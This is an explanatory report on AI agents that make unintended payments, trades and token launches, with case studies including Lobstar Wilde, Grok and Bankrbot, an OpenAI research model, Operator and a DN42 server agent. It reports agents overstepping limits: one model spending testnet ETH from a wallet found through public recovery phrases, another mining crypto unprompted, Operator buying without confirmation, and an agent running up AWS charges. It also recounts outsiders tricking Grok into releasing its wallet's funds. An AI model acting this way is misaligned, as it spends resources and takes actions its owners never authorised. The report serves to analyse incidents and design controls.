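# Unintended Financial Actions by AI Agents and How to Contain Them

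## What counts as an unintended financial action by an agent?

In February 2026, a user on X asked Lobstar Wilde, an AI trading agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent all of its LOBSTAR, another cryptocurrency token. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog valued the transfer at about $250,000, and other estimates are higher.

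An agent here is an AI model connected to tools, so that its output can trigger actions without a person carrying out each step. An unintended financial action is a payment, purchase, trade, debt or token launch that the person responsible for the agent neither asked for nor would have approved. The definition includes "nor would have approved" because owners never spell out everything. For example, an agent sent to book a flight may pay a baggage fee that nobody mentioned, and most owners would not object. This condition also makes the definition harder to apply, because someone has to judge afterwards what the owner would have approved, and the main evidence is often the account of an owner who has just lost money.

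Ordinary trading losses don't count as unintended financial actions. Nik Pash, who built the agent Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 in SOL and told it to make $1 million. If it had lost all the money on bad trades, the result would have been poor, but the agent would still have been doing what Pash asked. Counting such losses would mean recording many agent failures whenever markets fell. A trade the owner had prohibited does count, even if it makes money.

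The definition also excludes deliberate fraud by an agent's owner, because the agent is doing what its owner wants. Spending limits and approval steps that the owner sets won't stop this kind of fraud, which is a matter for the police and the courts. The definition does include fraud by an outsider against the owner.

### From request to settlement

A language model produces text. To connect one to a payment tool, a developer gives it the tool's name, its purpose, and the values it needs, such as a recipient and an amount. To make a payment, the model writes a short structured message, known as a tool call, containing the tool's name and the values for that payment. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, stresses that the model never runs anything on its own. Other code reads the message, carries out the operation and returns the result, and the exchange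 repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

At the writing stage, the model may name the wrong recipient, misjudge the amount, or follow an instruction that an outsider planted in a web page (prompt injection). The resulting message can still be correctly formatted in all of these cases, so software that checks only the format will let it through.

The software that reads the message can also make mistakes. It may treat conversation as a command, which is one reason to prefer structured tool calls to a program that searches free prose for decisions. It may also get the units wrong. Blockchains record amounts as whole numbers of very small units. For example, one ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, is 10^18 wei. The Ethereum documentation page *Transactions* decodes a real token transfer whose amount field is 990,206,452. That is about 990 tokens if the token divides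 into a million units, but only about a billionth of a token if it divides into 10^18, as ether does.

No money has moved yet when the request goes to a signer, the component that turns it into a valid transaction. On a blockchain, the signer uses a private key, a secret number that authorises transactions from one account. *Ethereum accounts*, another page of the same documentation, describes the key as 64 hexadecimal characters, from which software derives the account's public address. Anyone who has the key can spend the account's funds. A wallet is software that holds and uses keys, while the funds themselves are entries on the blockchain's ledger.

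A signature proves that the key was used, but not that the owner wanted the payment. Once a payment is signed, the network treats the agent's mistake as the owner's own act. A signer that approves every request adds no protection, and a thief who copies the key can sign elsewhere. A human reviewer may not help much either if the wallet displays only the raw transaction, a string of hexadecimal characters. The Ethereum documentation calls approving such a string "blind signing" and describes a remedy, Clear Signing, in which the wallet translates the string into a sentence, such as an offer to swap 1,000 units of one token for a minimum amount of another.

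After signing, the wallet broadcasts the transaction to the network, where it waits with other pending transactions until a validator, one of the computers that process them, includes it in a block. The block later becomes "finalized", after which only an attack costing many billions of dollars could alter it. Validators check whether the transaction is valid but not its purpose, so the network can settle a payment that should never have reached it. Ethereum's guide for newcomers, *Holding the keys to your digital future*, warns that transactions cannot be reversed and that crypto has no customer support.

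Every transaction also costs a network fee. Ethereum measures computation in units of gas, and a simple transfer takes 21,000 units. In an example from Ethereum's documentation, Bob sends Alice 1 ETH at a price of 200 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether). He pays a fee of 200 × 21,000 = 4,200,000 gwei, or 0.0042 ETH, so his account falls by 1.0042 ETH. Fees elsewhere can be far smaller. Solana's base fee is 0.000005 SOL, or a twentieth of a cent when one SOL costs $100. The fee for a simple transfer pays for computation and does not rise with the sum sent, so it does little to discourage a very large mistake. But an agent with an empty account cannot make transactions on the network until it gets some money, which matters in one of the cases below.

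### Contracts and tokens

A blockchain account can belong to a program, called a smart contract, as well as to a person with a private key. The contract is stored on the blockchain, holds its own balance, and runs as written when a transaction calls it. It has no private key, and on Ethereum nobody can change its code once it is deployed. One call can trigger many actions, including transfers and the creation of more contracts.

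A token is a tradable unit that such a program keeps track of. Most Ethereum tokens follow a common template, ERC-20, which the Federal Reserve (2020) called arguably the primary reference point for what a token is on public blockchains. On Solana, two shared programs hold the instructions for all tokens, and each token has its own "mint account", which, according to Solana, stores the token's supply, its decimals and the authorities over it.

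Creating a token on Ethereum means sending a transaction with no recipient and the new contract's code in the data field. The transaction passes through the same signer as a payment and may carry no money beyond the fee. A control that checks only the amount leaving the account could miss it.

### How a card payment differs

When an agent pays by card, the signer's job falls to a payment network and a bank. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, shows the usual arrangement. As Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes it, the user enters the card details a single time. For every purchase after that, the user checks what the agent is about to buy, what it costs and which card will pay, and approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or something similar. The network issues a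 substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge lands on the real card. (The industry calls this substitute number a token as well. It has nothing to do with the tokens that agents launch on blockchains.)

The agent never sees the real card number. The bank and the card network can still decline the charge, and the user keeps the card's protection for eligible disputes. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* gives defective goods as an example. It is less clear whether the same protection helps a user who approved a purchase that the agent had chosen badly, since the approval leaves a record of what the user authorised.

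A blockchain payment lacks most of these later checks, so controls have to apply before the transaction is signed or be built into the contract that holds the funds. Some products combine card and blockchain payments. The Paypers' *MoonPay launches MoonAgents Card for stablecoin payments* describes a virtual Mastercard that draws on the user's blockchain wallet at the moment of purchase. The shop sees an ordinary card payment, but the money comes from a balance that the owner has authorised a smart contract to access.

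### Ability, permission and intention

Accounts of these incidents often fail to distinguish between what an agent was able to do, what it was permitted to do, and what its owner wanted. Ability depends on the tools, keys and balances the agent can use. Permission comes from the owner's instructions and the system's rules. What the owner wanted covers more than either, and much of it is never written down.

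*When agentic AI goes rogue with crypto* (2026), Steven Boykey Sidley's opinion column in Currency, retells how *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest eggs for delivery. Operator bought a carton and had it delivered, and Fowler was charged $31. He had wanted only a search, but Operator was also able to buy, and the confirmation step OpenAI had built between searching and buying did not trigger.

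In June 2026, an OpenAI research model was given the task of updating a crypto trading prototype and deploying contracts on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network whose currency has no value outside testing. Deploying contracts there still requires a fee. OpenAI had not provided a funded wallet or given the model permission to spend from an account it found by itself, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the model derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases (lists of words that software can use to regenerate a private key), checked 362 addresses, and spent from one that held enough. OpenAI wanted the contracts deployed and the model was able to deploy them, but it lacked permission to spend the funds. Nobody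 lost anything of value, but the spending still counts as unintended because the definition depends on approval, not damage.

Pash had given Lobstar Wilde the wallet along with the goal, so the transfer was arguably within the agent's permission, even though it clearly went against what he wanted. A stricter rule about whose funds an agent may use would have stopped the OpenAI model but would not have prevented this transfer.

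### Four kinds of failure

The known cases sort into four kinds, by what the agent did with the money or the asset.

- Unplanned issuance: the agent creates a token, or more units of one, that nobody had planned. In March 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, became the apparent author of 17 tokens launched through a crypto service called Bankrbot. One reached a market value of $30 million, according to OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025). That summary is itself AI-generated, and its claim that Grok "exploited a loophole" needs caution.
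- Wrong amount: the agent sends or spends a sum its owner did not intend, including any sum at all where the right one was zero. Lobstar Wilde's transfer and Fowler's eggs both belong here.
- Ungranted funds: the agent uses money, credit or other resources that nobody gave it for the purpose. Besides the OpenAI model, this covers ROME, an experimental agent from an Alibaba-affiliated team that attempted to mine cryptocurrency during its training without any prompt to do so, as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports.
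- Induced payment: the agent pays because an outsider got it to, whether by prompt injection, a false invoice or a sad story.

The kinds overlap. Lobstar Wilde's transfer was partly an induced payment, because a stranger's plea prompted it. But the stranger asked for 4 SOL, and the size of the loss came from the agent's side, so the transfer fits better as a wrong amount. The Grok case is difficult for a different reason. One company runs the chatbot and another runs the service that acts on its output, so it is unclear who is answerable. Bankrbot's developers cut the connection.

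### How far agents can already pay

On 30 April 2025, Visa announced in the press release *Find and Buy with AI* that it was opening its network to developers of AI agents, and promised consumers substitute card credentials and spending limits they could set themselves. On 16 September, Google released an open protocol for agent payments that covers both cards and stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to an asset such as the dollar (Weiss, 2025, *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins*). Later that month, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe added a checkout to ChatGPT. OpenAI said users confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. Retailers objected to the fee, few people used the checkout, and OpenAI retired it in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

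Crypto companies have been more willing to remove the person from transactions. Coinbase, an American exchange, introduced Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. In its announcement, which ForkLog reproduces, the company advertised them as letting an agent manage funds and transact "without human intervention". Lourdesamy notes in *Coinbase Launches ‘Agentic Wallets’ to Power Autonomous AI Payments* that the private keys stay inside Coinbase's infrastructure. The model can therefore request a signature but does not hold the key.

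It is hard to say how much traffic there is. Coinbase claimed at the launch that x402, its protocol for paying for web services automatically, had carried over 50 million transactions, and PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* repeats that figure. Sidley's column gives more than 100 million by the end of 2025, which does not fit with Coinbase's number. Neither count shows how much money moved or how many of the payments were tests.

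By November 2026 an agent could have its own account. On 12 November the stablecoin company Wirex (2026) announced Navoka, an invitation-only agent with its own bank account number, debit card and stablecoin wallet, separate from the user's. ChatGPT Wallet followed a day later for US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan. Visa then launched an experimental, invitation-only wallet that lets agents earn and spend stablecoins. By default its agents ask their owner before every payment, according to CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD*.

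*OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to stop approving each purchase. They would instead set a spending limit, a product category or a period of time, and leave the buying to the agent.

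## How did chatbots come to issue tokens that nobody had planned?

In the launches of March 2025, Grok only wrote public replies on X. Other companies' software read those replies and created the tokens. According to BlockTempo (2025), a Chinese-language crypto news site, this became possible on 7 March, when X users could first question Grok by tagging its account in a post. Crypto traders immediately began asking it for token names.

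### From a name to a token

A user with the nickname domin asked Grok to name a token that Bankrbot could launch. Bankrbot is the automated account of the crypto project Bankr. It carries out trades and token launches that people request in ordinary posts. ForkLog (2025) reproduces Grok's answer: "For BankrBot deployment, suggest 'DebtReliefBot' as the name and 'DRB' as the ticker." Grok added that the names were short and memorable and suited the bot's financial focus.

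Bankrbot then launched DRB through Clanker, a tool that creates tokens on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network, though the OECD's summary names a different blockchain. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025), an article for the crypto publication Bankless, links to the original posts. Bankrbot's launch post came 76 seconds after Grok's reply, according to the posting times encoded in X's post numbers.

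Clanker also opened a market in the new token. It puts the entire supply, 100 billion units in DRB's case, into a pool on Uniswap, an exchange made up of smart contracts. Buyers pay ether into the pool and take tokens out, which raises the price. The creator doesn't have to put up any money or find a first buyer. Clanker locks the initial supply in the pool, so the creator cannot withdraw it and leave holders with nowhere to sell.

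Other users copied the method. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) counts 17 tokens, including DRB. One user asked for a dog-themed name and got Pawsome (PAWS). Another asked Grok to name its official mascot token and got Grokster (GRK). Grokster's market value reached $10.3 million before falling to $3.6 million, according to BlockTempo.

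The launches stopped on the day they started. Clanker let anyone trigger a payout of the trading fees it held for a token's creator, and someone triggered one to Grok's wallet. Roughly six and a half hours after DRB's launch, a user tricked Grok into giving away about 4 ETH of those fees. About three hours later, Bankr's anonymous founder, known as Deployer, announced that Bankrbot would no longer respond to Grok. If the block took effect immediately, all 17 launches happened in under ten hours.

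The Block's report of 13 March links the block to the launches, but also quotes Deployer saying that Grok was not built to manage a wallet. Deployer's announcement of 7 March gives only one reason, to protect Grok's future fees. Bankr apparently acted because of the theft and did not consider the launches themselves a fault.

### Who gave the command?

The published accounts disagree about what prompted Bankrbot to deploy the token. In Peaster's version, Grok supplied a name and the user deployed the token through Bankr. The Block says Bankrbot complied with a request from Grok's reply. According to BlockTempo, domin asked Grok for a name and told Bankr to deploy the token once Grok had answered. Privy's *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025), a promotional case study by the company that supplies Bankr's wallets, says Grok itself triggered the launch to raise funds for US national debt relief.

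Privy's version is the easiest to reject, because Grok's reply does not mention raising funds. Grok was asked about names and recommended one, without ordering anything.

Peaster's version is incomplete. The creator's share of DRB's trading fees goes to the wallet attached to Grok's account, not domin's, so Grok's wallet must have been set as the creator's at launch. This would happen if Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as the request. Bankrbot did act on Grok's posts later that day, which is how the 4 ETH left the wallet. Grok may not have needed to address Bankrbot, since a reply on X normally notifies the other accounts tagged in the conversation.

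BlockTempo's account fits this evidence best. A person decided there should be a token and arranged for Bankrbot to act, Grok filled in the name, and Bankrbot treated the result as Grok's launch. The exact wording of domin's post would help settle the matter, but the three news reports paraphrase it differently.

The launch went as domin planned, but it was an unintended action for xAI, since nothing suggests that the company asked for a token. xAI probably would not have approved one, because Elon Musk said in November 2023 that his companies would never create a cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2023).

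Grok's later statements are weak evidence of what happened on 7 March, because they are new text written in response to new prompts. Within days it was posting that it had created DRB without human intervention, and BlockTempo reports that traders chased the token as a result. ForkLog reports that in the same month, after a series of leading questions, Grok named GrokCoin as its memecoin and supplied a contract address.

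### How Grok's account acquired a wallet

Bankr generates a wallet on Base for an X account the first time that account interacts directly with Bankrbot, according to The Block. The owner doesn't have to sign up. Privy's software creates the wallet, manages it on a server and ties it to the X account. Anyone who can log in to that account can also control the wallet through Bankr's website. Privy advertises this setup as a convenience because people can use crypto without thinking about a wallet.

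The design assumes that a post expresses what the account's owner wants. That is reasonable for most personal accounts but not for Grok's, because xAI runs the account and any stranger can prompt Grok to write something.

Privy's *Bankr Twitter bot guide* shows how few steps a bot of this kind needs. The guide contains sample code for developers, and Bankr's own program may differ. The sample bot works as follows:

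1. Every ten seconds, it looks for new posts that mention it.
2. It sends the text of each post to a language model, which returns an action and its details, such as a token launch with a name and a ticker.
3. If the action is a launch, it looks up the wallet of the post's author and creates one if none exists.
4. It sends the name, the ticker and the wallet's address to Clanker, which deploys the token.
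5. It messages the author with the new token's address.

The bot first contacts the author in the last step, when the token already exists. The sample code for sending money also creates a wallet for recipients who don't have one, so an account could acquire a wallet without ever writing to the bot.

Bankr required an account to hold 5 million Bankr tokens, worth about $1,600 by BlockTempo's estimate, before it could launch anything. This could have stopped DRB, because Grok's wallet held too few, but The Block reports that someone from the Bankrbot community sent the missing tokens. If the launch came 76 seconds after Grok's reply, this person either reacted very quickly or had funded the wallet in advance, in which case Grok's account already had a wallet before it named DRB. The launch was therefore less automatic than it looked. Bankr checked only what the wallet held, so a stranger could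 meet the requirement on Grok's behalf.

No other step checked whether xAI wanted a token. Grok was answering a question, Bankrbot needed a name and a ticker, Privy's software needed an account to attach the wallet to, and Clanker needed a properly formed request. Asking Grok to confirm in a public reply would not have helped much, because Grok would have written the confirmation too.

The companies also had little reason to slow launches. BlockTempo reports that all of Bankr's revenue was to go to holders of two tokens, and that the market value of one, BNKR, rose from $20.1 million on 8 March to almost $32 million within three days. On 10 March, Base's official account wrote that "AI is owning wallets, making markets, and generating revenue". These commercial interests are a reason to discount the more excited accounts of what Grok did.

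Launching a token has since become easier. Bankr dropped the holding requirement within days. As of August 2026, according to Bankr's support page *How Do I Launch a Token?*, a standard user can launch up to 50 tokens a day, including by tagging Bankrbot on X, and Bankr pays the network fees. By default, the wallet that receives the token's fees also gets 15% of the supply, released over two years. Bankr has tightened one rule, and now only the wallet entitled to the token's fees can claim them.

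### What DRB was worth and what Grok's wallet earned

News reports give very different figures for DRB, mostly because they describe different days. Market value here means the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. Holders could not have withdrawn that amount, because heavy selling would have pushed the price down.

| Date | DRB market value | Fees to Grok's wallet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
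| 9 March 2025 | High of $16.7 million | Not given | BlockTempo |
| About 10 March | $15.7 million | $182,600 | BlockTempo |
| 10 March | Not given | Over $200,000 | Base's post, in ForkLog |
| Three days after launch | Not given | $270,000 | Bankr's developer, in ForkLog |
| Within three days of launch | High of $38 million | Not given | Peaster |
| 13 March | High above $30 million | Over $500,000 | The Block |
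| 14 March | Well below its peak | Over $600,000 since the theft | Peaster |

BlockTempo's and Peaster's figures can both be right only if the price more than doubled shortly after BlockTempo published, which is possible in a market this volatile. By 19 May 2026 the market value was about $6.1 million, according to FX Empire's *DebtReliefBot (DRB) Profile & Statistics*. That is 84% below the peak Peaster reported.

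The fees come from trading. BlockTempo says the pool charges 1% on each trade and the creator receives 40% of that, or 0.4% of the amount traded, while The Block puts the creator's rate at 0.25%. Peaster reports $25 million of trading in one day, which at these rates would have earned Grok's wallet between $62,500 and $100,000. Fees could therefore double within a few days, so reports that give different totals could all be correct.

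Part of the income arrives in DRB, so the dollar total also depends on DRB's price. In *Grok’s Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, mleejr put the fees at nearly $1 million by 31 March 2025. mleejr promotes the token, so the figure should be treated with some caution. In AlphaGrowth's *Hey Bankr ft @mleejr & @grok $DRB* (2026), a recorded discussion from January 2026, mleejr claimed more than $1 million in fees, including almost 115 ETH, and said that Grok's wallet had become the largest holder of DRB.

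### Did agents on Moltbook launch tokens on their own?

Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit where AI agents can post, opened in January 2026. Most of its active agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets people host their own agent. Within days, users on X were saying that these agents had launched their own currencies. The tokens mentioned most often are MOLT, SHELLRAISER and SHIPYARD, but the evidence that agents launched them is uneven.

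MOLT is the best documented of these tokens. It launched on Base, and The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* cites blockchain data showing over $100 million of trading through Clanker in its first 24 hours, on 30 and 31 January. Its market value peaked at $93 million, and DL News' *What is Moltbook?* reports that it then fell by 75%.

These figures show heavy trading but not that an agent decided to create the token. CoinDesk (2026) reported on 30 January that none of the Moltbook-themed memecoins was officially connected to the site. One of them, MOLTBOOK, came from Bankrbot, and Moltbook's X account had reportedly claimed the token's fees.

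SHELLRAISER, a token on Solana, is named after a Moltbook agent. The claim that the agent "autonomously deployed" the token comes from a post by the X commentator Mario Nawfal, reproduced in xpay's *The first agent-launched crypto coins* (2026). xpay sells spending controls for agents, so alarming stories help its business. According to the article, SHELLRAISER rose 7,000% in four hours to a market value of about $10 million, then lost 80%.

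Solflare's *Shellraiser Price Today* confirms that the token exists and had 6,578 holders in April 2026, with more than 70% of the supply in ten wallets. Its ownership figures are not fully reliable, because it also lists the 20 largest wallets as holding 108% of the supply, which is impossible. Holder counts also cannot show whether a person or an agent chose to launch the token.

The evidence for SHIPYARD is the weakest. xpay describes it as a token on Base that reached about $7 million and involved "honeypots", contracts that let people buy a token but not sell it. xpay says agents' owners lost over $100,000 to these contracts, but the article gives no contract address or transaction for checking these claims.

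Even a confirmed contract would show only which address deployed the token and when. A person can sign from an address that carries an agent's name, and several products make this easy. Moltpump lets a person create an agent identity on Moltbook and launch a token in one process, which that person signs. The launcher described in Clawnch SOL's *Agent Skills* scans Moltbook every minute for posts containing a trigger word and deploys the tokens they describe. A person could write such a post. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, notes that some people appeared to be posing as agents on the site.

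*When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook, gives further reason for doubt. It concludes that the site's agents are not fully autonomous, because people write the configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, its posting rules and the subjects it engages with. Some owners specify a lot, while others leave the agent considerable freedom. An agent that promotes a token may therefore be doing what its owner configured it to do.

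*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to distinguish agents that act on a schedule from those that people prompt. It measures how irregularly an account posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. A value below 0.5 suggests an agent waking on a timer, and one above 1.0 suggests a person intervening. The study's main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown of the site. The measure can indicate whether a person prompted a post, but an agent on a timer may still be following its owner's plan to launch a token.

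Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, examined 2.19 million posts on the site and found that 62.8% carried out token-minting protocols, mainly one called MBC-20. The agents making these posts barely overlapped with those holding conversations. Over a million posts in a set format look more like repeated instructions than separate decisions to create a currency.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that the agents that posted most about crypto belonged to coordinated clusters, and that a small number of operators seemed to be running many agents to promote tokens. Only 35 of the 137,485 posts in its sample explicitly discussed the MOLT token. This casts doubt on xpay's story of a swarm of agents deciding that it needed a currency, although agents could have traded MOLT without posting about it. *Form Without Function* (2026) leaves open how much Moltbook's agents influence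 real transactions.

This evidence does not establish that an agent launched any of the three tokens without human direction. Settling the question would require the agent's configuration, its prompts, and a log connecting its tool calls to the signed transaction. There is also no evidence that an owner objected to a launch, so these tokens cannot count as unintended actions in the way DRB can.

### Who can an unplanned token harm?

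Buyers are the most exposed. Anyone who bought DRB near its peak and held it until May 2026 lost most of their money, and Privy counted 96,000 separate traders in the first two weeks. Many memecoins collapse without a chatbot being involved. Fortune reported that when xAI announced Grok in 2023, an unrelated token with the ticker XAI rose 175% and then fell back. In 2025, Grok also appeared to endorse the tokens, since its own account had named them and went on to promote one. Clanker's locked pool protects holders from a creator who removes the trading money, but not from a falling price.

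Buyers can also end up with the wrong token. Bitquery's *MOLT (Moltbookl) Token on Base* lists a second token that uses the MOLT ticker at a different address. Anyone can copy a ticker, and a token that no company planned has no official announcement identifying the original address.

A token creates a different problem for the person or firm whose name it carries. xAI had not launched the tokens that carried its chatbot's name, but it was left with a wallet of growing value, protected only by the login to Grok's X account. Selling the wallet's DRB could lower the price for other holders, and spending the fees could look like approval of the token. Deployer suggested using the money to buy and destroy DRB, which would have involved xAI further. Leaving the wallet alone made it a target, and in May 2026 an outsider used a Morse code post to take 3 billion DRB from it, according to CryptoSlate's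 *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

Moltbook's position was less clear, because its account reportedly claimed fees from a token that CoinDesk described as unofficial. A company that takes fees from a token will find it harder to argue that it had no connection to the token.

The agent's operator may also count as the token's issuer, particularly if the launch records name the agent's wallet as the creator's. The risk is more direct for people who give their own agents launch tools. ClawHub lists an add-on called *Pump.fun Token Launcher* (2026) that lets an agent create real tokens on Solana from its owner's wallet. A security review in May 2026 marked it "suspicious", partly because the code does not require confirmation before a launch. The review recommends using a separate wallet with a low balance. That would limit what the owner can lose in fees, but the agent could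 still put a token on sale to the public in the owner's name.

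## How do agents send or spend too much by mistake?

Giving an agent a separate wallet limits the owner's losses to what the wallet holds, but other people can add to that amount. Strangers had sent the agent Lobstar Wilde the LOBSTAR tokens it gave away on 22 February 2026, and on paper those tokens were worth several times the $50,000 that Nik Pash had put in.

### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens

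Pash built the agent on OpenClaw and for some weeks gave it no money and let it talk only to him. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written as pashpashpash, he says he got bored with this and gave it a wallet, an X account and access to trading software. "Told him make no mistakes," he wrote in a launch post that HODLFM reproduces. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash focused more on the agent's desires and autonomy than on guardrails, because he thought developers should shape an agent's motivations rather than tell it what not to do.

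Strangers soon created the LOBSTAR token, named the agent's wallet as the recipient of the trading fees, and sent it 5% of the supply. After that, when someone on X begged for money, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send them the tokens, and post a mocking comment. Pash enjoyed this, so the tips were not unintended, though they did little for the goal of making $1 million.

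A request for 4 SOL, worth about $320, led to the big transfer. The sender blamed the uncle's tetanus on "a lobster like you", as Coin360 quotes the message. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR as usual, but then sent its entire holding of about 52.4 million tokens.

Estimates of the loss start at $250,000. SolanaFloor puts it at $441,000 and Pash at roughly $450,000. The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, apparently because there were too few buyers. Pash, who had paid nothing for the tokens, could hardly have sold them for $450,000 either.

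The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misreading of the stranger's request. That is probably wrong, because the agent bought about the right amount of tokens for a 4 SOL tip, so the mistake came after the purchase.

### A decimal error or a lost memory?

*AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives the intended amount as 52,439 tokens and the amount sent as about 52,439,000, which would be a thousand times too many. Confusing token units could easily cause such an error. SOL divides into a billion small units and many Solana tokens divide into a million, so software that used SOL's scale for one of these tokens would send a thousand times the intended amount.

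The dollar values fit too, but they are weak evidence. If the whole transfer was worth $441,000, 52,439 tokens were worth $441. At the $250,000 valuation, they were worth $250. The tip of $300 to $320 lies between the two, but any tip of that size would have been about a thousandth of what the agent held.

A better test of the decimal explanation is whether any tokens were left. Suppose the agent held B tokens and bought P more for the tip. A decimal error would send 1,000 × P, while emptying the wallet would send B + P. These amounts are equal only if B is 999 times P. If B were smaller, the network would have rejected the transfer because the wallet could not cover it, and if B were larger, some tokens would have stayed behind. Pash and SolanaFloor both report that the agent sent everything, so the decimal explanation is right only if B happened to be 999 times P. Sikder's account is also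 third-hand, and someone may have divided the transfer by a thousand to get the "intended" figure.

The agent posted another version, in which it had tried to send a beggar $4. At 0.84 cents a token, that would be about 476 tokens, so the transfer would have been about 110,000 times too large, which fits neither explanation. Like Grok's later posts about DRB, this account is text a model wrote after the event.

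Pash's own explanation starts with a crash. The agent's conversation history contained a tool name that exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider's servers rejected every new request and the agent did nothing for over six hours. Pash still does not know what produced the name, but he was running an older version of OpenClaw and believes its developers have since fixed the fault.

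When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts to a file, then replaces the older messages with a summary. The crash prevented both steps, because the prompt comes only when the conversation is nearly full, and writing the summary requires a working call to the model. Pash tried to force a summary, got the same error, and had to start a new session.

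The new session still had the files describing the agent's personality and tools, but none of them mentioned the 5% allocation. Pash told the agent to read its old conversations, and it picked up the habit of tipping beggars from them. It then bought tokens for the new tip, checked its balance only after the purchase, and treated the whole balance of 52 million as the amount it had just bought.

This account is the more convincing of the two because it explains why the wallet ended up empty. The reset explains why the agent didn't already have the balance, but not why it failed to look for it. Pash says the agent read the old transcripts and found its earlier purchases there, so the earlier balance checks may have been there as well.

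The agent also had enough information to notice the mistake without memory of the allocation. If $300 had bought 52 million tokens, each token would have cost about 1/1,500 of the price implied by SolanaFloor's valuation. Checking the balance before and after the purchase, as Pash now recommends, would have shown how many tokens it had bought. A cap on each payment would probably have stopped the transfer too, if the software could price an obscure token in dollars.

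### Was the transfer staged?

Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the agent's wallet did profit from the attention because it received a fee on LOBSTAR trades. SolanaFloor reports about $42 million of trading in the token within 24 hours, and Pash writes that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. He also says the token's market value had recovered within an hour of the transfer. One reader commented under his post that the incident looked like a new playbook for crypto scams.

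This shows that Pash had something to gain, but not that he planned the transfer. He could not have been sure that giving 5% of the supply to someone likely to sell it would push the price up. Other OpenClaw users could also check his account of the crash, because it includes the error message and the limit that caused it. But nearly everything known about the agent's internal state comes from Pash, and the blockchain records the transfer but not the reason for it. The full log of the new session would show whether the agent chose the amount by itself. Evidence of a link between Pash and the recipient would support the traders' suspicion, but neither SolanaFloor nor Sikder reports one.

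### Eggs, servers and five-dollar charges

Lobstar Wilde was allowed to give money away but got the amount wrong. OpenAI's Operator made a purchase it should not have made at all. In February 2025, Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave his address, and Operator bought eggs. It needed his logins for grocery delivery services to compare prices, and the same logins let it place an order.

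AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the exact charge as $31.43, which is a strange result for a search for cheap eggs, even if it includes delivery. The request is a little ambiguous, because someone who supplies a delivery address might want a delivery. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter confirmation rules and better detection of ambiguous requests.

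The published accounts give no sign that Fowler's grocery login had its own spending limit. The main protection was the confirmation step, which depended on Operator detecting that it was about to buy something. According to AARP, OpenAI's later agent mode in ChatGPT also requests permission before purchases, and OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers.

A much larger bill came from an agent that was renting servers. In May 2026 it tried to join DN42, a hobby network whose members practise the routing methods used on the internet's main links. In its first message, posted on 9 May and reproduced in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), the agent said its user wanted it to connect to the network and index it. It had a key to the user's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing by use, that would expire the following week.

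The agent also said its instructions did not allow it to write code in git repositories, where programmers keep shared files, so it asked an administrator to register it. The members told it to read the guide and get its owner's permission. It later submitted a registration request after all and set up servers on AWS. The owner shut it down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30. If all the charges came from those 24 hours, the agent spent about $272 an hour.

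The owner, or whoever wrote the instructions, had thought about what the agent might do to other people's code. The only spending limit mentioned in the message is the key's expiry date, which restricts how long an agent can spend but not how much. An open-ended task makes this worse, because a task like "index the network" has no defined stopping point. One of the address ranges that Lan Tian discusses, fd00::/8, contains 2^120 addresses, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 4 × 10^19 years. The agent must have scanned far fewer addresses than that.

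The bill may not have been entirely the agent's fault. Lan Tian's headings include "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", and AWS charges for outgoing traffic, so some members may have run up part of the cost on purpose, which would make that part an induced payment. Lan Tian also had to deduce what the owner wanted, and one member doubted that an agent had written the first message. The word "bankrupted" in the title is probably a joke, since Lan Tian filed the post under "Fun" and a bill of this size is not evidence that anyone became insolvent.

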